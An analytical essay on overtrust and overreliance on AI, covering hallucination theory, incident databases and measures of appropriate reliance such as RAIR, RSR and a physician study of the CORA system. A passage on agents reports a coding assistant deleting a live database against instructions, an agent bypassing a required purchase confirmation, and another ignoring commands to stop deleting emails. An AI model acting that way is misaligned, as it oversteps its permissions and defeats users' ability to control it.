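# Overtrust and the Argument That Incompetent AI Is Dangerous

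## The claim that AI is too stupid, and the step it leaves out

Overtrust means trusting a machine more than its reliability warrants. Psychologists and engineers developed the idea while studying pilots, ships' crews and plant operators who depended on automatic equipment. It has since become important to a dispute about artificial intelligence. Some people fear machines more intelligent than humans. Many critics reply that AI is dangerous because it is too stupid: it recommends the wrong treatment, cites court cases that never happened, or drives into an obstacle.

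The argument that incompetent AI is dangerous skips a step. A wrong answer usually hurts no one until somebody acts on it. So the argument also depends on a premise that often goes unstated, that people and institutions rely on AI more than its reliability warrants. If they didn't, an incompetent system would mostly be a waste of money.

### Two authors who state the premise

In *Smart Machines Are Not a Threat to Humanity*, the Edinburgh computer scientist Alan Bundy (2017) answers Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and others who had warned that AI might end the human race. He thinks they wrongly picture intelligence as a single scale, like IQ, that machines are climbing. In his view, intelligence has many dimensions, and an AI system can be very high on one and at zero on the rest. For example, Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, could not move the pieces on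 the board.

Bundy argues that the danger begins with how people judge AI. A human who plays Go at world level is probably bright in other ways, so people assume the same of a program that does. They "ascribe too much intelligence" to narrow systems, he writes, and then expect them to work outside their expertise. He gives the example of a diagnosis system that recommends the wrong treatment because the patient has a disease beyond its range.

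Bundy concedes that AI has no monopoly on bugs, and that any computer system in a safety-critical post can do harm. What he thinks is different about AI is the expectation it creates, since a display of intelligence in one area leads people to assume it in others. Several of his remedies accordingly aim at the user's beliefs. He wants systems to contain a model of their own limits and to warn people when a task falls outside them, and he wants designers to have a duty to spell those limits out. (He also asks for better ways to verify the software, which is a remedy for the stupidity itself.)

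Bundy expects such failures to threaten individuals, not humanity, unless a dumb machine has the authority to fire weapons of mass destruction. His example is the Strategic Defense Initiative, a 1983 American plan for satellites that would detect Soviet missiles and destroy them with x-ray lasers within seconds, too fast for any person to intervene. Earlier warning systems had mistaken a moonrise and a flock of geese for an attack, but human operators were there to prevent retaliation. Bundy thinks people overestimated the machine before anyone had built it.

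Two years later the economist Gary Smith (2019) put the premise more bluntly in *AI is dangerous, but not for the reasons you think*, writing that the real danger is that "we think computers are smarter than us". To demonstrate it, he invented 1,000 people, declared that half of them had suffered heart attacks, and used a random number generator to fill in their household spending in 100 categories. The healthy half spent more on small appliances and household paper products. Some such pattern was almost certain to appear, because a hundred comparisons of random data yield about five statistically significant differences at the usual 5 per cent threshold.

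A person who saw this result would dismiss it, because paper towels do not protect the heart. Software that only searches for correlations has no grounds for discarding it, and if the software is a black box, the user never sees the pattern and so cannot reject it. Smith's real-world example is a company that tested web page colours in nearly 100 countries and concluded that British customers would buy more from a teal page than from a blue one. The coincidence in the data did the company no harm until it changed the colour and sales fell.

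Both pieces have aged in places. Smith illustrated AI's stupidity with the sentence "I can't cut that tree down with that axe; it is too thick", in which a reader has to work out what "it" refers to. Current systems do that easily. Bundy's example systems each did one job, whereas a single system today can draft a letter, write a program and prove a theorem. The unevenness he described has survived in a milder form, though. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) tests how reliable the leading models are at their worst, using elementary tasks that people expect a machine to get right every time. It gives examples that are easy for people but that several models, from different companies, get wrong. This arguably makes Bundy's point harder to act on. A user who assumed that Deep Blue could diagnose a rash would soon have found out otherwise, but the same assumption about a current chatbot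 and the next question will usually be right, which leaves the user with little to go on in guessing where the exceptions lie.

### Between the error and the harm

Suppose two parents, each with a feverish toddler, ask a chatbot how much children's paracetamol to give. It tells both of them 15 millilitres, when the correct dose is 7.5. The first parent checks the label on the bottle, sees the discrepancy and gives 7.5. The second gives 15 without checking. The chatbot made the same error both times, so the second child's double dose also depended on the parent trusting the answer.

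The number of harmful errors is roughly the number of answers, times the share that are wrong, times the share of those that someone acts on. The severity of each error is a separate matter. Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and readers catch half the errors and act on the other 50. If a better system makes only 60 errors, but readers trust it more and catch just six, they act on 54, so the better system leads to four more harmful errors. These numbers are hypothetical, and readers don't necessarily become less vigilant as a system becomes more reliable. But the example shows why neither a long list of AI errors nor a falling error rate can settle whether the critics are right without some evidence about how people use the answers.

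### Why a language model can be fluent and wrong

Most current versions of the argument concern large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A language model takes some text and computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Developers first train the model on an enormous amount of writing, which is called pretraining, and then train it further to follow instructions and give helpful replies.

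That procedure includes no step that checks whether a sentence is true. Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev (2026), in *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science*, stress that the same mechanism produces true and invented statements with equal fluency, so readers cannot reliably tell them apart by their wording. A false statement that a model presents as fact is called a hallucination. For example, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. One answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", another described an investment fund on the New York Stock Exchange, and the third answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none replied that it did not know or asked for context.

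Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining would lead to hallucinations even if the training text contained no mistakes. Their proof compares writing statements with an easier task, sorting statements into valid and invalid. Any language model can be used to sort statements by accepting those to which it assigns a probability above some threshold and rejecting the rest. Leaving aside correction terms that are often small, the model's error rate in writing is at least twice its error rate in sorting, so unavoidable sorting errors make writing errors unavoidable too.

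Correct spelling and grammar are easy to sort from errors because they follow patterns that recur millions of times, so chatbots seldom misspell anything. A stranger's birthday follows no pattern, and the 364 wrong dates look just as plausible as the right one. In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues derive a rule of thumb that the hallucination rate for a class of facts is at least about the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of birthdays appear only once, the pretrained model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Capital cities appear over and over, and models rarely get them wrong.

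This result describes a model fresh from pretraining. Later training removes many of the errors, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models works against it, because most tests give no credit for "I don't know", and a guess at least has a chance of earning a point. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on a set of short factual questions:

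| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

On accuracy alone the older o4-mini comes out slightly ahead, although it gave nearly three times as many false answers.

Newer models recall far more facts. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark of factual recall, the most accurate model, Claude Fable 5.2, answers 79 per cent of questions correctly. The remaining fifth includes questions it declined to answer as well as those it got wrong. Most chatbots can now also search the web, which removes one cause of made-up answers, but as Sharpton and colleagues point out, a model can still misread the sources it finds.

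Sources differ on whether the problem is permanent. Sharpton and colleagues call hallucination an inherent consequence of generating plausible text. OpenAI says it is not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer when uncertain. The positions are closer than they sound, since a model that declined more often would mislead fewer people but also answer fewer questions. Neither source doubts that today's chatbots still hallucinate.

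### Trust, reliance and the gap between them

In ordinary speech, "trusting" a machine can mean feeling confident in it or simply doing what it recommends. In *Trust in automation*, a review of several decades of research, Lee and See (2004) distinguish the two. They define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is behaviour, such as engaging the autopilot or pouring the recommended dose.

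Lee and See describe trust as an attitude that people form from their beliefs about a system, which come from what they have seen and heard of it. That attitude shapes what they intend to do, though they may not act on the intention. Overtrust is trust that exceeds what the system can do, and distrust is trust that falls short of it. Their examples of overtrust include the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after its automated navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. For distrust, they cite paper mills where some operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit.

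In their terms, the mistake Bundy describes is trust with low "functional specificity", which means holding one opinion of a whole system instead of a separate opinion of each function. Someone who trusts a chatbot's drug doses because it writes good cover letters is making this mistake.

Other things besides trust affect the later links of the chain, so people can trust a system without relying on it, or rely on it without trusting it. A parent may have complete faith in the chatbot and still follow the label, because the bottle is already in her hand and asking would take longer. Lee and See describe industrial operators who trust the automation but have no time to engage it, or who find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Another parent may think chatbots are often wrong and still pour the dose one gives her at three in the morning, when the label has worn off and the pharmacy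 is shut. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists saving time and reducing workload among the reasons other than trust that people rely on a system. Lee and See add that operators sometimes hand control to automation just to find out how it behaves, even though they know performance will suffer.

They also report that Dzindolet and colleagues found that people said they preferred automated aids to human ones, but were then more likely to leave the automated aids unused. This complicates measuring reliance with a questionnaire.

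The standard terms for this behaviour come from *Humans and Automation*, in which Parasuraman and Riley (1997) call overreliance on automation "misuse" and its neglect or underuse "disuse". They note that disuse often follows frequent false alarms. Later writers, including Ibrahim and colleagues, mostly use the terms "overreliance" and "underreliance". Overreliance means relying on a system more than its reliability warrants. Underreliance means rejecting or ignoring its output when following it would have been better, as when a parent disbelieves the correct dose given by the chatbot and guesses instead.

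Many experiments use a simpler test, counting any acceptance of wrong advice as overreliance. This test can give a different result from the definition. A nurse who follows a dosing aid that is right 999 times in 1,000, and who has no practical way to check it, will one day accept a wrong dose without having relied on the aid more than was warranted. A student who copies every answer from a program that is right half the time is overrelying even when the answers happen to be correct. Researchers have since built formal measures that separate some of these cases.

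Bundy and Smith's premise is weak as they word it. Both describe an attitude, saying that people "ascribe" too much intelligence to machines or "think" computers are smarter than they are. But the harm comes from behaviour, and overtrust is only one cause of that behaviour. A survey of how much people trust chatbots could therefore neither refute nor prove the argument, because people who say they distrust chatbots may use the answers anyway, and people who trust them may still read the label.

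## Whether a faulty system can do harm without being trusted

Written out in full, the argument that incompetent AI is dangerous rests on five premises:

1. The system makes errors at the task people use it for.
2. Someone with the power to act relies on its output.
3. That reliance exceeds what the system's reliability warrants.
4. Nobody catches the error in time.
5. Harm follows.

The parent who gave a double dose of paracetamol on a chatbot's advice fits all five, because a chatbot is not reliable enough to use for a child's dose when the parent can read the label.

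Hardly anyone disputes that AI systems make errors, or that some errors do harm. Failing to catch an error overlaps with overreliance, which consists largely of not checking. The premises left to examine are 2 and 3, that somebody relies on the system and relies on it too much. If faulty systems could do just as much harm without either, the evidence about how people use AI would be irrelevant to the argument.

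Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, think a faulty system can do harm only if people rely on it. Before describing their experiments on whether people learn to distrust a misleading chatbot, they write that an unreliable system "can only cause harm to the extent that it persuades people" to believe it or follow its advice. They apply this to "many" of the risks, not all, and it fits the situation they study, in which one person talks to a chatbot and can ignore it. But "persuades" is a stronger word than "relies", and plenty of AI systems don't work by giving advice.

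### Harm where nobody seems persuaded

An agent is a program that uses a language model to choose actions and then carries them out, for example by running commands, sending emails or spending money. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions a coding assistant from the company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and an OpenAI agent, Operator, that made an unauthorised purchase by bypassing the required user confirmation. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists recent additions to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI. In one of them, an agent called OpenClaw reportedly tried to delete the emails of Summer Yue, who directs AI alignment work at Meta, despite her commands to stop. Nobody in these cases read a recommendation and found it convincing. According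 to the legal blog Inside Privacy, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that the autonomy of agents makes it harder for people to step in before a failure does harm.

Other people suffer from decisions they had no chance to refuse. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar et al., 2022) reports that MiDAS, an algorithm used by the state of Michigan, falsely flagged over 20,000 cases of unemployment benefit fraud. One of the accused, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. Being more sceptical of the algorithm would hardly have protected him. The same is true of the people harmed in two incidents that are also on Atherton's list. Discord's automated moderation reportedly banned more than 8,000 people over harmless images, and a robotaxi struck two pedestrians in the Chinese city of Zhuzhou.

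A faulty system can also do harm when the staff who use it distrust it. For example, a caseworker's manager may require her to open an investigation whenever the software flags a claim, or else justify in writing why she ignored the flag. She thinks half the flags are nonsense, but she has 60 to get through by Friday, so she opens the investigations, including those into claimants she believes were wrongly flagged.

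In all these examples, it is at least plausible that somebody was using a system they shouldn't have. But errors also happen when people have excellent reasons to rely on a system. In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) imagine a task at which a person is right 60 per cent of the time and an AI system is right 99.999 per cent of the time. A person who is unsure of the answer should accept the system's answer, even though it will be wrong, on average, once in 100,000 cases.

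*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) counts every acceptance of wrong advice as overreliance. That definition includes that one case and the nurse's one wrong dose from a nearly perfect dosing aid. Fok and Weld object that this makes the verdict depend on luck. They would rather judge the strategy, and consider relying on an AI system appropriate whenever one should expect it to do better than the person. Nobody in their example relied too much by that standard, but the harm still happened.

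### Delegation as an earlier act of reliance

A defender of the argument can reply that these cases do involve reliance, but that it came earlier, when somebody connected the agent to the inbox or, in Michigan, decided to let an algorithm flag claimants. The usual definitions allow for this. Ibrahim and colleagues define overreliance to include handing a system a task that people should have kept, as well as adopting a wrong output. Parasuraman and Riley have a separate term, "automation abuse", for when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the consequences for human performance, which they say can lead operators to misuse or neglect the system. In Bundy's worst case in *Smart Machines Are Not a Threat to Humanity*, officials also make their mistake early, when they give a dumb machine authority over the weapons.

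The cases involving agents depended on trust too. Replit's assistant had orders not to do what it did, so whoever gave it access was relying on it to obey. Operator's user was relying on the confirmation step. In both cases, people relied on the system to behave as expected, which they could have avoided, at least in principle. For example, someone who withholds a database password does not have to rely on the agent to follow instructions.

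The reply also works for people who cannot refuse a decision, because premise 2 does not require the victim to be the one who relies on the system. In Russell's case, the opinion of MiDAS that mattered was the state's. The warning therefore has to reach whoever relies on the system, even if someone else is harmed. Several of Bundy's remedies involve telling users about a system's limits, which would not have helped Russell unless the state had listened too.

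The caseworker is a harder example. She relies on the software in the behavioural sense, whatever she thinks of it, so premise 2 holds. But the people above her may not trust it either. Raji and colleagues mention a facial recognition pilot by New York's transit authority that went ahead despite a reported error rate of 100 per cent. If the people in charge knew that figure, an exaggerated belief in the software's accuracy can't explain why they went ahead.

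An agency might keep a bad system because it is cheap and other people pay for its mistakes. Suppose a fraud detector saves an agency $10 million a year and costs wrongly accused claimants $30 million. The agency itself gains by relying on it. That reliance exceeds what the system warrants only if the claimants' losses count too, so premise 3 has to include losses to everyone affected.

Pointing to an earlier decision doesn't address the unlucky error, because in that case someone clearly did rely on the system. Premise 3 is unnecessary for harm here, but it may still be necessary for the critics' conclusion. Over 10 million decisions, the system in Fok and Weld's example would make about 100 errors, and the person would make about 4 million. Some of the system's errors might be terrible, but unless they are vastly worse than the person's, they are no reason to use the system less. When critics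 call AI dangerous, they presumably mean that people would be better off relying on it less or checking it more, which requires premise 3.

A more serious problem with the reply is that it can rescue premise 2 from almost any counterexample. Atherton's list includes a humanoid robot that reportedly kicked a boy during a public demonstration in Xinjiang. The organisers presumably relied on the robot in the sense that they switched it on and expected it not to kick people. But people rely on every ladder and toaster in that sense, so premise 2 would mean little more than that someone used the system.

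In another entry, chatbots on the Character.AI platform reportedly exposed an 11-year-old to sexual and violent content. Reading such messages can harm a child who neither believes them nor acts on them. The company arguably relied on its chatbots to be suitable, but calling this overtrust would require evidence that it thought them safer than they were.

The weakest premise consistent with all this is roughly that *someone who could have stopped a system's output from taking effect let it do so with fewer safeguards than its error rate and the possible losses warranted*. This can happen because a user finds the output persuasive. Bundy and Smith's premise, that people overestimate how smart machines are, describes a common reason for it, but the weaker premise could be true even if every user distrusted every system.

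### Putting numbers on the argument

Multiplying the earlier count of harmful errors by the loss each one causes gives a rough formula for the total harm:

harm = uses × error rate × share of errors acted on × loss per error

"Acted on" has to include errors that take effect automatically. For an agent that nobody supervises, the share is 100 per cent by design.

Suppose that every error that gets through costs the same. The figures below are invented:

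| System | Uses | Error rate | Errors | Share acted on | Harmful errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 30% | 30 |
| Improved | 1,000 | 2% | 20 | 95% | 19 |
| Improved, with more use | 3,000 | 2% | 60 | 95% | 57 |

People catch most of the poor system's errors and almost none of the improved system's, but the improved system still does less harm for the same amount of use. Even if nobody ever checked it, 20 errors would get through, compared with 30 from the poor system. A loss of vigilance can cancel out an improvement only if the new error rate is higher than the old error rate multiplied by the share of the old errors that people acted on. The poor system had an error rate of 10 per cent and people acted on 30 per cent of its errors, so the threshold here is 3 per cent. A system with a 4 per cent error rate would therefore do more harm than the poor one if people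 acted on more than three quarters of its errors.

With a 2 per cent error rate, the improved system produces more errors in total than the poor one only after about 1,600 uses. Whether that makes it more dangerous depends on what people would have done otherwise. The additional 2,000 uses produced 40 errors but also 1,960 correct answers. If people would otherwise have guessed, they may well be better off.

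Loss per error is unlikely to stay fixed. Someone who finds a chatbot good at recipes may start asking it about contracts. If the average loss doubled, the improved system's 19 errors would do as much harm as 38 of the old ones, more than the poor system's 30. But people may check most carefully when the stakes are highest, in which case the errors they miss will tend to be minor.

Rabanser and colleagues measure an agent's safety by multiplying the probability that it breaks a rule by the expected severity when it does, which resembles the formula above. They leave the result out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaved safely 99 per cent of the time and caused a catastrophe the other 1 per cent could still get a respectable average.

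### Overreliance in the AI Incident Database

Incident reports are an obvious place to look for real numbers to replace the invented ones, but a raw count of incidents is not enough. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the count depends on how readily people report incidents, how much they use AI, and how often that use leads to harm, so a rising count could come from any of the three.

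Ibrahim and colleagues estimated how many AI incidents involve overreliance. They gave three language models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) the titles and descriptions of 1,339 entries in the AI Incident Database and asked whether each incident was an example of overreliance on AI. All three models answered yes for 147 incidents, or 11 per cent, and only these were counted. They report that the number of such incidents rose between 2015 and 2025 and that their share of all incidents did not fall.

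The instructions for labelling incidents as overreliance excluded deliberate misuse, deepfake scams and errors with no human element. They included cases in which a lack of human supervision led to harm, and cases in which AI was the sole decision-maker where human judgment was needed. The labels therefore assume that the reply about delegation is correct. An agent that acts with no reviewer can count as overreliance regardless of what anybody believed about it, so the 11 per cent figure doesn't measure how many incidents began with someone trusting a system too much.

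The labels are also only moderately accurate. One of the researchers coded 100 incidents without seeing the models' answers, and agreed with the models on 78 of them. After correcting for agreement expected by chance, the score is 0.53, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models flagged about 70 per cent of the incidents that the researcher considered overreliance, and the researcher agreed with about 70 per cent of the models' flags.

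If the same rates held for the whole database, the models would have flagged roughly 100 of the 147 incidents correctly but missed about 200 others, and the true share would be closer to a quarter than a tenth. Even this correction is shaky, because Ibrahim and colleagues describe a sample of 50 flagged and 50 unflagged incidents, but their results table shows the models flagging 37 per cent. They consider the labels good enough to describe trends, but say stronger claims would need more human coders and a larger sample.

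More coders might not settle the matter, since people disagree about incident reports too. For the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently rated the severity of harm in ten incidents from the same database. Their agreement was only 0.31 on a similar scale, and the update suggests this was partly because the reports were incomplete.

The trend is also hard to interpret because the mix of incidents has changed. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* attributes 35 per cent of all the incidents it covers to malicious actors, but 57 per cent of those from 2025. Since Ibrahim and colleagues leave out scams and other misuse, an increase in scams lowers the share of overreliance even if people use AI exactly as before. Eleven per cent of all incidents is about 17 per cent of the non-malicious ones when malicious actors account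 for 35 per cent, and about 26 per cent when they account for 57. Overreliance could therefore become more common among non-malicious incidents while its share of all incidents stays the same. The MIT AI Risk Repository also finds that the proportion of incidents due to a lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025, and the growth in fraud may be part of the reason.

The entries also don't represent all the harm that AI does. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, points out that such databases depend on media coverage, so they miss unreported incidents and overrepresent those involving large, English-speaking companies. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), journalists report more incidents when AI is in the news and fewer once it becomes routine, and the second effect is probably larger.

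The editors' choices also affect which incidents are listed. Atherton's list for May to July 2026 has a cluster of incidents from Kosovo because he searched for them after reading about manipulated media around an election there. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

Some kinds of overreliance are probably much more visible than others. A lawyer who cites an invented case does so in a public document that the opposing side has good reason to check. Atherton groups 19 of the 148 new incidents under failures in legal, policy, journalistic and other formal records, including a tribunal in India that reportedly relied on invented precedents. A parent who relies on AI and gives the wrong dose may never find out, and the mistake is even less likely to reach the news.

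The entries also vary widely in size, since an entry can describe a single death or a pattern affecting thousands of users. Mengesha and colleagues found 12 entries from 2025 describing conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. They estimated that those 12 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations. A category's share of the entries is therefore a poor guide to its share of the harm.

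Even a complete record of harmful incidents would leave out most of the errors that somebody caught, so researchers couldn't use it to work out the share of errors that people act on. The dispute over reliance is about this part of the formula. To estimate it, researchers have to show people output that the researchers already know is wrong and count how many of the errors people act on.

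## How to measure whether reliance on AI advice is appropriate

It is hard to count how often people act on wrong AI output. If a chatbot tells a student that the capital of Australia is Sydney and she writes "Sydney" on her worksheet, she may have copied the chatbot, or she may have already believed it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that nobody can infer reliance when a person's own first answer matches the advice.

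Most researchers get around this by asking every question twice. The participant answers alone, sees the AI's advice, and then keeps or changes the answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reviews 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance, and 20 of them used this two-stage design.

### Two rates for two kinds of mistake

Once researchers know the first answer, they can pick out the cases in which either the person or the AI was right, but not both. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, defined two rates for these cases:

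- Relative AI reliance (RAIR): among cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right, the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR): among cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

Someone who always knew which answer to pick would score 100 per cent on both RAIR and RSR. Someone who always followed the AI would have a RAIR of 100 per cent and an RSR of zero, and someone who always ignored it would have the reverse. A low RAIR therefore indicates underreliance, and a low RSR indicates overreliance. Cruder measures don't distinguish between the two. Eight of the 22 studies, for example, report how often people changed their answer after seeing the advice, which counts changes for the better and for the worse alike.

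### A study of 46 physicians

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measures both rates in 46 physicians working in dermatology. The physicians used CORA, a system that searches clinical guidelines and a dermatology textbook and has a language model answer from the passages it finds. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions. For every question, the physician first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer with the passages it cited, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and answered again. Nobody told the physicians when CORA was wrong.

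Their accuracy rose from 70.8 per cent to 82.6 per cent. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. The paper gives the middle two rows of this table, and the other two follow from its totals:

| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
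| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |
| All | | 736 | 608 |

The study had no comparison group that reconsidered each question without CORA's advice, so Chanda and colleagues can't say how much of the improvement came from that advice. Most of it probably did, because all 110 corrections happened when CORA was right. If rethinking alone had caused much of the improvement, some physicians should also have corrected themselves in the 44 cases where CORA was wrong too, although its wrong advice may have prevented some corrections.

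RAIR was 110 out of 171, or 64.3 per cent, and RSR was 31 out of 48, or 64.6 per cent. In other words, the physicians turned down good advice and gave in to bad advice about equally often, roughly one time in three. But because CORA was usually right, the number of mistakes was far from equal. They kept 61 wrong answers that CORA could have corrected, and gave up 17 right answers when CORA disagreed. (They also seem to have changed six right answers that CORA agreed with, which neither rate counts.)

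Chanda and colleagues conclude that the physicians were selective in following CORA's advice. Physicians adopted CORA's answer 64 per cent of the time when they were wrong and it was right, and abandoned their own answer 35 per cent of the time when they were right and it was wrong.

### What happened when a citation seemed to support the answer

Both rates changed dramatically depending on whether the physician thought that at least one of the cited passages supported CORA's answer:

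| | No passage seemed to support it | At least one did |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
| RSR | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

Physicians usually accepted a right answer when they saw support for it. When they saw support for a wrong answer, they gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases, compared with two of 25 when they saw no support. Chanda and colleagues suggest that physicians did not reliably notice when a passage covered the right disease and drug but did not establish the answer.

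That explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't establish that the citations caused the change. It didn't assign good and bad citations at random, and the physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer. A physician who was already partly persuaded may have read a passage more generously, despite instructions to judge support separately from correctness. The RSR figures also rest on only 48 decisions.

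*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found a similar trade-off with explanations. Explanations with examples led to a higher RAIR than those listing the features behind a prediction, but to a lower RSR than no explanation. This is consistent with the examples making people follow the AI more often without helping them tell when it was wrong.

The overall share of appropriate decisions can rise even when people get no better at overriding wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations in ordinary language raised that share by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and 3.8 points with another. But participants who saw explanations overrode wrong advice 37.7 per cent of the time, compared with 40.0 per cent for those who saw none, a difference well within chance. The overall share presumably rose because people followed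 the advice more and the advice was usually right.

### A bad decision or bad luck

RAIR and RSR both measure the outcomes of decisions, not whether the strategy behind them was sensible, so Fok and Weld's objection about luck applies to them too. A physician who rightly defers to a more accurate system will eventually give up a correct answer by doing so, which will lower her RSR.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) turned this objection into a way to measure reliance in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They add that scoring by outcome treats all mistakes alike. Following the AI is a minor misjudgment when it is slightly less likely than the person to be right, and a serious one when it is much less likely.

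Guo and colleagues start with the *reliance level*, which is the probability that a person chooses the AI's answer, given that it differs from their own. To say whether that level is too high or too low, they compare the person with an imaginary rational decision-maker who has to choose between the same two answers. This gives two reference scores:

- The *rational baseline* is the better of two simple policies, always following the AI and never following it.
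- The *rational benchmark* is the score of someone who looks at each case and both answers and picks whichever is more likely to be right.

The difference between them is the most that combining the person and the AI can add. People overrely if they rely on the AI more than the rational decision-maker does, and underrely if they rely on it less, so a single unlucky case no longer counts as overreliance.

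People can also follow the AI the right number of times but in the wrong cases. To separate the two problems, Guo and colleagues imagine a decision-maker who follows the AI as often as the real person did but chooses the best cases for it. The gap between the benchmark and this decision-maker's score is the *reliance loss*, which comes from following the AI too often or too seldom. The gap between the imagined decision-maker's score and the real person's is the *discrimination loss*, which comes from following the AI in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the difference between the benchmark and the baseline to compare experiments with different scoring.

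### The physicians by this standard

Chanda and colleagues do not use this framework, but their counts are enough for a rough version of it. CORA was right in 473 + 171 = 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5 per cent. Following it every time would therefore have beaten the physicians' 82.6 per cent, even though the physicians discriminated between good and bad advice.

| Way of deciding | Right answers out of 736 |
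|---|---|
| Physicians alone | 521 (70.8%) |
| Physicians with CORA | 608 (82.6%) |
| Always following CORA (the rational baseline) | 644 (87.5%) |
| Following CORA as often as the physicians did, but in the best cases | 648 (88.0%) |
| Picking the right answer whenever either had it | 692 (94.0%) |

The last row is an upper limit on the benchmark, since no one could always tell who was right. It exceeds the baseline by 48, the number of cases in which the physician was right and CORA was wrong.

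The physicians disagreed with CORA 219 times, excluding cases in which both were wrong. They adopted CORA's answer in 127 of those cases, a reliance level of 58 per cent (assuming that those who gave up a right answer switched to CORA's). A decision-maker who always knew who was right would have done so in 171, or 78 per cent. The physicians therefore underrelied on CORA, and lost 692 − 648 = 44 right answers as a result. They lost another 648 − 608 = 40 by following it in the wrong cases, a figure that includes the six answers they changed when CORA agreed with them. As shares of the 48, the reliance loss is 0.92 and the discrimination loss is 0.83. These add up to more than 1 because the physicians got fewer answers right than the baseline.

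The citation effect also looks different when we judge the physicians' strategy. Among disagreements in which one side was right, CORA was right in 121 of 144 cases where a passage seemed to support its answer, and in 50 of 75 where none did, so it was reasonable for physicians to give more weight to answers that seemed supported. But even without apparent support, CORA was right twice as often as the physician, and physicians deferred to CORA in only 19 of those 75 cases. Misleading citations led physicians to give up 15 right answers, which is a real harm that better citations might have partly prevented. That is fewer than the 33 right answers from CORA that physicians rejected when no passage seemed to support them.

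These results don't show that dermatologists should always follow CORA's recommendations. The physicians could not have known that it would be right 87.5 per cent of the time, so it would be unfair to call their caution irrational. The study also used only questions for which CORA classified its evidence as sufficient, fewer than half of the original set, and it may well do worse on the rest. The calculation also counts every wrong answer equally, although missing a melanoma is much worse than choosing the second-best cream for eczema. The framework of Guo and colleagues can account for such differences, but only after someone assigns a value to each mistake.

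### Overreliance and underreliance in the same data

The choice of measure can reverse the conclusion about the physicians' reliance. Ten of the 22 studies in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* use what the review calls the traditional view. The review defines overreliance in this view as a wrong final answer after wrong advice, and underreliance as a wrong final answer after right advice. The physicians ended up wrong in 61 of the 92 cases where CORA was wrong (66 per cent), but in only 67 of the 644 where it was right (10 per cent), which looks like serious overreliance. The two problems appear about equally common when measured by RAIR and RSR, and the physicians appear to underrely on CORA when measured by the reliance level.

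Much of the disagreement between the measures comes from the 44 cases in which the physician and CORA were both wrong. The traditional view attributes all of them to overreliance, although the physicians had made their mistakes before they saw any advice. RAIR and RSR exclude these cases. They also use a separate denominator for each kind of mistake, so the 17 right answers that physicians gave up weigh as much as the 61 wrong answers they kept. The reliance level pools all the cases in which the physician and CORA disagreed, and CORA was right in most of them.

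Guo and colleagues also noticed that in several earlier studies, people with an AI did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they should have followed its advice more often. Yet these studies found that most of the loss came from people accepting wrong advice. Both can be true, because a person can follow an AI too rarely overall and still follow it when it is wrong.

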